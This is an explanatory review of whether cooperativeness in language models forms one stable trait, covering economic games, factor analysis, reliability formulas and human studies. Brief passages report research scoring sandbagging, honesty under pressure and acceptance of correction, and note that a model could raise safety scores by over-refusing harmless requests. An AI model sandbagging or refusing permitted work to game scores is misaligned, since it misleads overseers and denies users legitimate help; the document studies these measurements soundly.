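# Is cooperativeness in AI models one stable trait that a few tests can measure?

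## What would it mean for an AI model to have one cooperative disposition?

A large language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. Companies now build these models into agents that negotiate, buy things and divide resources for people, often while dealing with another agent. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used tests from experimental economics and psychology, mostly simple games played for points, to find out how cooperative the models are. Cooperation here means giving something up or taking a risk so that a partner or group does better. Prosocial behaviour is a wider term for anything that benefits others, including giving, sharing, trusting, helping and cooperating.

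An AI model with one cooperative disposition would tend to cooperate across different situations. If it cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side can gain by betraying the other, it would probably also share a windfall, trust a stranger with money and spare a common resource. Researchers often write as though models have such a disposition. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models in six games and concluded that "cooperative disposition is a distinct, measurable property" of language models. But they measured a profile of six numbers for each model, which may not reflect a single trait. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, asked more directly whether a model that cooperates in the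 prisoner's dilemma also trusts and makes fair offers. He argued that earlier studies used too few games to distinguish a quirk of one game from a general tendency.

### Three claims in one phrase

The idea that an AI model has one cooperative disposition involves three claims. The first, unity, is that different cooperative behaviours go together, so models that cooperate more than others in one game also share, trust and show restraint more than others elsewhere. The second, stability, is that a model keeps its tendency to cooperate when someone rewords the instructions, repeats the test or changes the situation. The third, economy, is that a few tests are enough to predict how the model will behave in all the others.

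Each can be true while the other two are false. Suppose four models play two games, one about cooperating and one about giving, and score 80 and 80 per cent, 80 and 20, 20 and 80, and 20 and 20. If each model gets the same scores however the games are worded, the scores are perfectly stable, but there is no unity, because a model's score in one game does not predict its score in the other. A tester would need twenty tests to measure twenty unrelated behaviours of this kind.

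In another case, two models score 80 in both games and two score 20 in both, but which two score high changes with every new wording. Unity holds under any one wording, but the results don't help a tester predict which models will score high under the next.

A few tests can be enough to predict a model's scores even if its cooperativeness is neither a single trait nor stable. Suppose a model plays ten giving games and ten trusting games, and scores either 20 or 80 on each. It gets the same score on every giving game and the same score on every trusting game, but its giving score doesn't predict its trusting score, so there is no single trait. Describing a game as a business deal turns every 80 into a 20 and every 20 into an 80, so the scores aren't stable either. But someone who knows this rule can test the model on one giving game and one trusting game and work out its scores on all twenty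 games under both descriptions, forty scores in total.

Real data will be messier than this. Perhaps the most awkward case in practice is one where a model has a lasting, general tendency to cooperate, but each game measures it only weakly. Cooperativeness would then be a single, stable trait, but a short test would still fail because scores would depend more on the peculiarities of each game than on what the games share.

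### The games and their payoffs

Two concepts recur in research on games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which no player can do better without another doing worse. In a social dilemma the two differ, because each player gains by not cooperating even though all do better if all cooperate.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In Affonso's main version, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. In a single round, cooperating shows a willingness to risk getting 0 so that both players can do better. However, Affonso's models played ten rounds, and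 the instructions stated this. A player may then also cooperate to encourage its partner to cooperate later, and that motive disappears only in the last round.

The meaning of a cooperation rate also depends on the exact payoffs. Affonso's "harsh" variant raises the reward for betrayal to 7. Two players who took turns betraying each other would then average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would earn by always cooperating, so a low cooperation rate in that variant is not necessarily a failure.

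The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. The psychologists Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, analysed a German study in which each member of a group of four received 4 euros and chose how much to pay into a common account. The experimenters doubled the account and divided it equally, so each euro paid in returned 50 cents to every member, including the payer. If all four pay in everything, each takes home 8 euros. If nobody pays, each keeps 4. If three pay in everything and one pays nothing, the three payers end up with 6 each and the free-rider with 10. Researchers read the contribution as willingness to pay for a common benefit, though it also reflects a guess about what the others will do. Kumar and colleagues added a second account, shared by all ten players in two groups. Their main score counted only payments to a player's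 own group, so a player who gave everything to the larger account would score zero.

In the dictator game, one player divides 100 tokens with a recipient who cannot refuse. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but Affonso reports that people typically give away 20 to 30 per cent. The total stays at 100 however the player divides it, so the pair gains nothing from giving. The game isolates giving from any hope of return or fear of refusal.

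If the recipient has a veto, this becomes the ultimatum game, and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. A responder who cared only about tokens would accept 1 out of 100, but human proposers usually offer 40 to 50, either out of fairness or because they fear a refusal. Some studies change who loses from a refusal, which changes what the game measures. In the German study's "spite game", a refusal costs only the proposer. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) uses a version in which it costs only the responder, and in part of the work it counts accepting even an unfair offer as cooperative, since acceptance leaves the pair richer. Someone who thinks that refusing a stingy offer upholds a useful norm would count the refusal as cooperative instead.

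The trust game has a sender and a receiver. In the German study, both began with 3 euros, the experimenters tripled whatever the sender passed on, and the receiver chose how much to give back. If the sender passes on all 3 euros, the receiver has 12. Returning 6 leaves both with twice what they started with, while returning nothing leaves the sender with nothing. The amount sent is the usual measure of trust and the amount returned the usual measure of reciprocity, but people may send money out of kindness, in the hope of a return, or both. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* subtracts what a person gave in the dictator game from what the same person sent in the trust game, and treats the remainder as the part sent in the hope of a return.

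In common-pool games, players choose how much to take out rather than how much to put in. Kumar and colleagues let ten players each take between 0 and 10 units from a stock of 100, then tripled what remained and divided it equally. Everyone ends with 10 units if all players take 10, and with 30 if nobody takes anything. If only one player takes 10, that player ends with 37 and the others with 27 each, so restraint lowers a player's own payoff. In Affonso's commons game, the stock and all payoffs collapse if the total harvest passes 70 of the 100 units, so players who hold back are partly protecting themselves.

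In Kumar and colleagues' version of the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort between 0 and 10, and each receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If all choose 10, each earns 10 points. If one player chooses 0 and the other nine choose 10, those nine lose 10 points each. A player who drops to 9 while the others stay at 10 earns 9 instead of 10, so nobody gains by slacking alone. The game is therefore not a social dilemma in the strict sense, and a low choice suggests doubt about the other players more than greed.

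Three further games complete Kumar and colleagues' set:

- a common pool with fines, in which a player can spend 1 token to cost an over-user in the same group 2;
- a collective-risk game, in which ten players pay towards a joint target of 100 tokens over ten rounds and, if they fall short, face an even chance of losing all their savings;
- O-Ring, a production game in which players draw on a shared pool to build the quality of their own contribution, the qualities within each of two groups multiply, and nobody receives the reward unless both groups succeed.

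O-Ring shows that it can be hard to tell whether taking more tokens or fewer is cooperative. By the published formula, players who all withdraw the same whole number of tokens must take at least 6 each to succeed. If they take 5 each, both groups fail. If one player held back and took 2 while the rest took 6, everyone would fail.

Popov and Thielmann have a theory of why such games should yield different results for the same person. They sort social situations by four features: a chance to exploit someone, a chance to respond to what someone has done, a conflict between gains now and gains later, and dependence on others whose behaviour is unknown. The dictator has only the chance to exploit. The sender in a trust game has that chance but also depends on someone whose behaviour is unknown, while the receiver mainly has a chance to respond. They argue that each feature brings out a different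 class of traits (respectively, unconditional concern for others, forgivingness and its opposites, self-control, and belief in other people's good will), so a person might score high in one game and low in another without being inconsistent.

### Cooperation and what resembles it

Altruism is the tendency most easily confused with cooperation. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define cooperativeness as a preference for joint outcomes, altruism as valuing the gains of other players, and competitiveness as a preference for relative advantage. They note that an agent can be both cooperative and competitive, as in team games, or neither. They had a language model write test items intended to measure one tendency at a time. The definitions alone cannot show whether these tendencies are distinct in the behaviour of actual models.

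In practice, cooperativeness differs from pure altruism mostly in being harder to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, asks applicants to distinguish the two. Its reason is that hardly anyone would deploy an agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma regardless of what the other side does, and on that view the highest possible cooperation rate is a bad result.

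Fairness concerns how shares compare. A responder in an ultimatum game who cares about fairness may reject a 90–10 split of 100 tokens, leaving both players with nothing in that round. Reciprocity means treating others as they treat you. A player who copies the partner's last move will cooperate nearly always with a cooperator and almost never with a defector, so a 50 per cent cooperation rate may reflect the choice of opponents as much as the player.

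Obedience to the user hardly arises when people play for themselves, but it matters a great deal with models because an AI agent usually acts for somebody. If the user has asked for as many points as possible, a model that defects may be following instructions, and a model that gives half the tokens away is giving away the user's property. A model that cooperates because its instructions describe it as kind and helpful has shown that it can follow a description. It is also unclear what "accepting a cost" means for a model. The German participants received real euros according to their choices, but a model has no use for the points. Researchers can still compare choices across models, but "cost" then means a lower payoff for the role the model plays.

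### What exactly takes the test

A language model's behavior in a game depends on its weights, the text that the tester supplies, and how the software samples an answer. The weights are numbers set during training, and they do not change during the test. Unlike a person, who comes to a game with a memory, a mood and a reputation, a model normally starts each run with no memory of earlier runs.

Part of that text is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Kumar and colleagues used it to tell each agent its group, the rules and the payoffs. A system prompt can also include a persona prompt, which tells the model to act as a certain kind of character. Romero and colleagues propose using system prompts to move a model up and down a seven-step scale from −3 to +3. The same weights may behave like two different subjects under two system prompts. It therefore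 seems best to attribute a score to the weights, instructions and settings together, unless there is evidence that it belongs to the weights alone.

Chance also affects a model's answers. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software samples from them; a setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. Affonso ran all trials at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. He also replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letter pairs such as J and F and shuffled their order, so that a preference for a word or position would not be mistaken for a preference for cooperation. Because answers vary between samples, tests need to be repeated, and Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each model. Even with repetition, an average can hide instability. A model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time may have the same 70 per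 cent chance of cooperating in every game, or it may be unstable, always cooperating under seven of ten wordings and never under the other three.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system is able to do. A propensity, or disposition, is what it tends to do under given conditions. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the system's level θ:

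P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here b is the difficulty of the task and a is the sharpness of the transition from failure to success. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The resulting curve is shaped like a hill, with success likely when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the factor A sets its peak at 1. The paper's example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and a system that is too cautious or too reckless misses it. Cooperation plausibly works the same way in a negotiation, where a system loses the deal if it concedes nothing and gains nothing from the deal if it concedes everything.

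The four propensities in that paper did not include cooperativeness, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' criticisms of existing tests apply to it too. A single summary score depends on the mix of situations tested, so a test made up mostly of dictator games will favour different models from one made up mostly of weakest-link games. Such scores also confuse propensity with capability when the situations differ in difficulty. A model may cooperate by accident because it cannot work out that 5 points beat 3, or it may tend to cooperate but empty the pool in a common-pool game because it misread the rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats assessments of both capability and propensity as necessary for judging hazards, and calls the science of both "nascent".

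### The proposal of 2023

Chan and colleagues made an early attempt to test cooperative tendencies on a large scale. They wanted many varied scenarios in ordinary language, each with the exact structure of the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma, or a game about choosing a punishment for someone who had broken an agreement. Paid workers wrote some scenarios, and text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, wrote 1,200 more. For the prisoner's dilemma, the writers had to explain why both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, why each side still prefers to defect, and why one side's advantage comes at the other's expense.

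Writing scenarios that were really prisoner's dilemmas turned out to be hard. The researchers rejected 34 of the 80 that people wrote, many of which were really other games. Hired checkers accepted only 34 per cent of the machine-written ones, and when the researchers rechecked a sample of the checkers' work, they found a false-positive rate of 0.85, compared with 0.28 for the dictator and ultimatum scenarios. The final set held 786 scenarios. Tests built from stories are more varied and realistic, but if a story is not a prisoner's dilemma, the answer is not evidence about behaviour in one. Games with stated payoffs avoid that problem, but they look much less like the situations an agent meets at work.

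Chan and colleagues posed the scenarios as multiple-choice questions and found that the larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions leaned more towards equal splits, proportionate punishment and cooperation. Telling the models that an interaction would happen once or repeat forever made no significant difference, although in game theory it should. Asking the largest model to play a game theorist sharply reduced equal splits in the dictator game and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while asking it to play an altruistic, wise or "tough but fair" character changed little. The researchers suggested that these three characters might be close to the model's default role.

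Text-davinci-003 advised one of the parties in 36 trial dialogues. Its first advice was cooperative in 29 of them, and it often kept to that advice even after being told that the other side was an enemy or could not be trusted. Chan and colleagues did not consider this clearly good, because a system that recommends cooperation despite strong evidence of bad faith is easy to exploit. They declined to say how cooperative a model should be.

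## How can one tell whether several tests measure one trait?

If cooperativeness is one trait, models that cooperate more than others in one game would tend to do so in other games too, so their scores would be positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together perfectly, 0 means that neither score helps to predict the other, and −1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises. Positive correlations are not enough to establish a single trait, because two or three separate traits can also produce them, as can features of the tests unrelated to cooperation.

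### The one-factor model

The simplest account of how one trait would generate test scores is

score of model i on test j = mean of test j + (loading of test j × trait level of model i) + error

or, in symbols, xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ. The trait θ is a factor, meaning an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the way scores rise and fall together. The loading λⱼ is the strength with which test j reflects the trait. The error covers chance and anything peculiar to that test. Charles Spearman devised factor analysis in 1904 to separate what tests share from what is peculiar to each, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to AI by treating tasks as the test questions and language models as the people answering them.

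To see what the model predicts, put every test and the trait itself on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of their scores:

corr(x₁, x₂) = mean of (λ₁θ + ε₁)(λ₂θ + ε₂) = λ₁λ₂·mean(θ²) + λ₁·mean(θε₂) + λ₂·mean(θε₁) + mean(ε₁ε₂).

The mean of θ² is 1 because of the rescaling. The other three means are 0 because we assume that errors are uncorrelated with the trait and with one another. This leaves λ₁λ₂, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.40.

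With four tests, the one-factor model makes a prediction that can fail. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 should equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. The other two ways of pairing the tests (1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3) should give the same product. If the three products differ by more than chance allows, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

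### Four games, two patterns

Different patterns of correlation between tests can have the same average. Suppose that many models play four games. In one hypothetical case, scores on any two games correlate at 0.30. In another, the games form two pairs, say two about contributing to a group and two about giving to a stranger. Scores correlate at 0.60 within a pair and at 0.15 across pairs. There are two correlations within pairs and four across them, so the average is (2 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.15)/6, which is also 0.30.

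| | Every pair at 0.30 | 0.60 within pairs, 0.15 between |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Products of correlations | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.36, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Eigenvalues | 1.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.9, 1.3, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.63 | 0.63 |

An eigenvalue is the variance along one weighted combination of the scores. Four rescaled games have a total variance of 4, and the eigenvalues divide it up, starting with the largest share that any single combination can take. In both worlds the best combination is the plain average of the four games, with an eigenvalue of 1.9. The next combination, the two contributing games minus the two giving games, has an eigenvalue of 1.3 where the games form pairs but only 0.7 where they do not. The paired games therefore need two factors, which correlate at 0.25 in this example. A model's average over the four games would not show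 whether it contributes or gives.

The first eigenvalue also exaggerates how much the games share. In the uniform world each game has a loading of about 0.55, so the trait explains 30 per cent of its variance, but the first eigenvalue is 1.9 out of 4, or 47.5 per cent. Even four unrelated games would give a first eigenvalue of 1, or 25 per cent. Principal component analysis, a popular shortcut, reports these larger shares. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) prefers factor analysis because a principal component absorbs the noise of individual tests along with what they have in common.

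Eigenvalues from real data also vary by chance. Parallel analysis, the usual remedy, generates random data with the same number of models and tests. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the one that random data typically produce at the same rank.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha as evidence that their tests belong together. For J rescaled tests with an average correlation r̄,

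α = J·r̄ / (1 + (J − 1)·r̄).

Four games with an average correlation of 0.30 have an alpha of 1.2/1.9 = 0.63, whether they measure one trait or several. The psychometricians Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) call alpha "uninformative of data dimensionality" because it depends only on the average covariance between tests, while the evidence about the number of factors lies in how the covariances vary around that average.

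Alpha gives a lower bound on reliability, the share of the variation in a total score that an equivalent test would reproduce. The bound can be very loose. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three hardly correlate, so alpha is near 0, yet a second measurement would return almost the same total. Cooperation scores would behave the same way if each were stable but they measured unrelated things. McDonald's omega, a common alternative to alpha, can't establish that the tests measure one trait either. *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* explains that omega starts from the one-factor model and is only as good as that model's fit.

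Alpha also rises with the number of tests. If twenty tests measure one trait, twenty others measure an unrelated trait, and the tests within each set correlate at 0.60, alpha for all forty is 0.94.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 AI models on 37 behaviours, including honesty under social pressure and acceptance of correction. The behaviours correlated at 0.54 on average and alpha was 0.978, which Petrova and Burden took as a sign that the behaviours "reliably measure a common construct". But 37 tests with an average correlation of 0.54 give an alpha of 0.978 however many factors there are. Even an average correlation of 0.10 would give 0.80. Their parallel analysis is better evidence of a common factor. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, against a chance threshold of 5.34, and no other eigenvalue passed its threshold. This supports a strong common factor but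 doesn't rule out a smaller second one, because with only 24 models, chance alone produces eigenvalues large enough to hide a moderate factor. Petrova and Burden also warn that the structure may be unstable because they had fewer models than behaviours.

### How many games a reliable score needs

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula for the effect of test length in 1910. If single games correlate at r, the total over n such games has reliability

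ρ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

This is the formula for alpha again, now used to predict reliability. Solving for the number of games gives n = ρ(1 − r)/(r(1 − ρ)), which becomes n = 4(1 − r)/r for a reliability of 0.80, a common target. A tester then needs four games if the average correlation between them is 0.50, ten if it is 0.30 (the formula gives 9.3), and thirty-six if it is 0.10. Six games, the number that Kumar and colleagues used, would reach a reliability of 0.72 at an average correlation of 0.30, but only 0.40 at 0.10.

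So how short a test can be depends heavily on a number that is easy to get wrong. The formula also assumes that the added games correlate the way the old ones do. Repeating one game many times is no substitute for adding different games, because repetition averages out the chance variation in a model's answers but not the effects specific to that game.

### Average levels and changes within one model

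A difference in average cooperation between two games is not evidence for or against a common trait, though people sometimes take a large gap as evidence against one. Suppose three models cooperate in 90, 80 and 70 per cent of rounds in a prisoner's dilemma, and give away 30, 20 and 10 per cent of their tokens in a dictator game. The averages are 60 points apart, but the correlation is 1. The gap does not affect the correlation because putting the scores on a common scale removes the mean μⱼ.

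When nearly all models score near the maximum, however, chance makes up more of the little variation left, and the correlations between tests shrink. In Petrova and Burden's study, sandbagging (hiding one's own abilities) had the weakest positive loading, 0.232, and models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on it. Sandbagging may be separate from the common factor, or the scenarios may have been too easy to reveal a connection.

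A correlation across models also doesn't show how two behaviours vary together within a single model. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on both cooperating and giving, so the correlation across models is perfect. If telling each model to think about long-term gain raises its cooperation by 10 points and lowers its giving by 10, the two behaviours move in opposite directions within every model, but the correlation across models is still perfect.

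In people, two measures can be related one way across individuals and the opposite way within one individual. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* notes that people who respond faster than others are often also more accurate, but the same person makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports on a comparison by Fisher and colleagues in six samples, in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people. The correlation within individuals varied a good deal, and for a few people it was negative.

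To learn how behaviours change together within a model, a researcher has to vary that model and measure each variant. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) does this for three models, running a separate factor analysis on the variants elicited from each and comparing the resulting factors. Narcissism, for instance, belonged mainly to the same factor in all three. Unlike a table of correlations across models, this kind of analysis could support a claim about what will happen to a model's giving when something changes its cooperation.

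### Few models, many of them related

Studies of language models often include only a few dozen models, so their correlations are less certain than those from studies of people, which can recruit thousands of participants. The usual way to approximate a 95 per cent interval for a correlation r is to transform it into z = ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(N − 3), where N is the number of independent models, and transform the two results back. For r = 0.50 and N = 25, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.75. If the typical correlation between games were 0.13, a tester would need 27 games to reach a reliability of 0.80, but only 2 if it were 0.75. With 100 models, the interval narrows to between 0.34 and 0.63.

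All of this assumes that the models are independent, but they rarely are. Companies release several sizes and versions of the same design, train them on overlapping text and fine-tune them with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same provider, or with the same basic architecture, tend to make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models shared more errors even when their makers and designs differed, so picking one model per company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

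*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) shows how much including related models can increase the uncertainty in a correlation. The study had 14 models, six of them from the Qwen family. By a standard measure of concentration, the sample was equivalent to about 4.08 equally represented families. For a correlation of 0.86 across the 14 models, the simple formula, which treats models as independent, would give an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.95. When the researchers resampled whole families instead of single models, the interval ran from 0.42 to 0.92.

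Shuffling scores does not solve the problem of related models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a test of whether alignment evaluations share common factors, in which the researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times and compared the real correlations with the shuffled ones. This is a sensible check against pure chance, but it treats each model as independent, so five models from the same family that all score high on everything count as five pieces of evidence.

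Adding more model families is not always safe either. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that pooling families improves statistical precision but averages over effects that may differ between them. Two cooperative behaviours might be correlated in one company's models but not in another's, and the pooled correlation would not describe either company's models.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

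Even if the correlations are strong and the sample is good, the shared factor could be something other than cooperativeness. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, uses mathematics tests to explain the two standard requirements. Convergent validity requires that a model doing well on one benchmark of mathematical skill should also do well on another. Discriminant validity requires that the two benchmarks correlate more with each other than either does with a quiz on geography or history. Otherwise, they may measure only performance on benchmarks in general. For cooperation, the other explanations to rule out include general ability, obedience to instructions and a habit of choosing whichever option sounds nicest.

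Tests that share a format can correlate even when they measure different traits. Suppose each score has a loading of 0.6 on a trait and 0.5 on a format, such as multiple choice, and that all the traits and formats are uncorrelated. Two tests of the same trait then correlate at 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if they share a format and at 0.36 if they don't. Two tests of different traits still correlate at 0.25 if they share a format. A researcher who used only multiple-choice tests would find positive correlations between all of them and might well mistake the effect of the format for a general factor.

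The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models, but its two main instruments were both personality questionnaires, so agreement between them could partly reflect their shared format. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the approach more strictly, measuring six personality facets of simulated users with three methods. In 99 per cent of 360 checks, the correlation between different methods of measuring the same facet was significantly above zero. That correlation was higher than those between different facets measured by different methods in only 79 per cent of checks, and higher than those between different facets measured by the same method in 71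 per cent. Only 68 per cent of checks met all three criteria, although almost all would have seemed valid on the first alone.

A shared judge can have the same effect as a shared format. Petrova and Burden had Claude Opus 4.5 score the conversations, and its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84). But any remaining preference the judge had for a certain tone would still push up the correlations among all 37 behaviours. Adding more AI judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that nine AI judges, whose errors correlated at 0.391 on average, were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

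General ability is probably the most serious rival explanation for correlations between tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard capability benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. Scores on any two games that reward careful reading of the rules will correlate to some extent for this reason alone. If each game correlates with ability at 0.60, ability alone produces a correlation of 0.36 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the partial correlation controlling for ability is (0.50 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.22. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a tester would then need fifteen games instead of four to measure what remains after removing ability with the same reliability.

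Petrova and Burden made this kind of check on 19 of their models and found that the common factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. They conclude that ability explains about half of the factor. With so few models, though, the interval for that correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be anywhere from 16 to 78 per cent.

### Taking size out of the scores of 4,395 models

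Kearns examined how much of an apparent general factor reflects model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. He fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each score from the logarithm of the model's size, measured in parameters, with a floor to allow for lucky guesses. Size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the task. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

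Kearns then compared several factor models with five factors each. The conventional model, which uses raw scores and ignores size, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. His own "structured capabilities model" lets size influence the factors and the factors influence the scores, and it also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped relationship. In this model, three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, and the other two were very small. He concluded that the dominant factor in the conventional model was a stand-in for size.

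The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the contrast suggests. Kearns also analysed the transformed scores without any information about size, and the three main factors took 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of scale, not the inclusion of size, therefore broke up the dominant factor. Removing size also left the scores with a good deal in common, since their average correlation was still 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue fell only from 11.70 to 9.34. The factors' shares also depend partly on rotation, the analyst's choice of axes for describing the factors. *One Capability or Many?* warns that a rotation that forces factors to be independent can spread a real general factor across several of them.

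Kearns also tested how well his model predicted scores, which is closer to what a short test has to do. He left out one task at a time and estimated factors from the other 18. He then fitted the lower four-fifths of scores on the missing task and used that fit to predict the top fifth. His model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It had a lower error than the principal components method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

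The sample is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac started with an earlier set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones, whereas he dropped only models with missing results. He also doubts that released models form an ordinary population, because companies may publish only the ones that test well and because the field changes quickly. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so the study cannot separate ability from skill with that format. Still, his basic point applies to cooperation games. Before naming a factor, a researcher should check whether an observable property of the models already accounts for much of it.

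Models that score well on one safety test can score badly on another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted badly, with an error index of 0.32 where researchers usually want 0.10 or less. Three factors explained 77 per cent, but even with over three times as many models as Kumar and colleagues tested, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not clearly decide between two factors and three. Two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89, but both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model could therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more of everything. Cooperation scores may have the same problem if some tests reward generosity and others reward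 resistance to exploitation.

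## Do people's cooperative choices form one trait?

Psychologists and economists asked whether cooperativeness is one trait in people before anyone asked it about language models, and they had better data. Their participants are separate individuals rather than versions of one another, they usually play for real money, and some samples include thousands of people. The findings don't necessarily apply to models. But a general cooperative trait seems more plausible in people than in models, so the human studies give some idea of how strong the evidence for one is likely to get.

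### The "cooperative phenotype"

In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand reported that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general and lasting inclination to give something up to benefit others. A phenotype is an observable characteristic, and the games can't show whether this one comes from genes or upbringing. In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018), 576 participants made four cooperative decisions once each: how much to give in a dictator game, how much to send and how much to return in a trust game, and how much to pay into a public good. They also played several games in which they could punish others. A factor analysis put the four cooperative decisions on one factor and the punishing decisions on another.

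*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) studied Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some of them played again in a second wave. Those who had given and contributed nothing in the first wave cooperated at an average rate of 21 per cent in the second, compared with about 60 per cent for those who had given and contributed everything and about 50 per cent for those in between.

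Peysakhovich and his co-authors claimed only "a substantial shared input" to all the cooperative decisions, and noted that some games also depend on what a player expects from others, or on a liking for equality, efficiency or returning favours. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that this claim calls for a different statistical model, with a general factor plus a separate factor for each game. The original study could not fit such a model because each person made each decision only once, which leaves no way to separate the peculiarities of a game from chance.

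### How much the games have in common

Reigstad and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people in four countries. Most were members of a Norwegian survey panel drawn from the population register. These panel members played for up to 2,000 kroner, and a few, chosen at random, were paid. Giving in the dictator game correlated with contributing to a public good at 0.22. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma correlated with contributing at 0.13 and with giving at 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlations with the prisoner's dilemma may be low partly because it offers only two choices, which limits how closely its scores can match those on a finer scale.

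In the other three countries, giving and contributing correlated at 0.31 among American adults, 0.13 among Austrian students and 0.12 among Swedish students. The difference between the Americans and the Austrians is larger than chance would normally produce, but it may not reflect a difference between countries, because the Americans answered a web survey and the students came to a laboratory.

Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, had 991 New Zealanders play eight games online, live with other players and for larger stakes than usual. One was a stag hunt, in which four players could each put 30 points into a project that paid out only if all four did so. Nobody can exploit anyone else in this game, because a player who holds back ruins the project. Even so, players who were willing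 to join also tended to give, trust and contribute more in the other games. Parallel analysis supported two dimensions, cooperation and punishment, which together accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in the nine decisions analysed, but two components would have accounted for 22 per cent even if the decisions had been unrelated.

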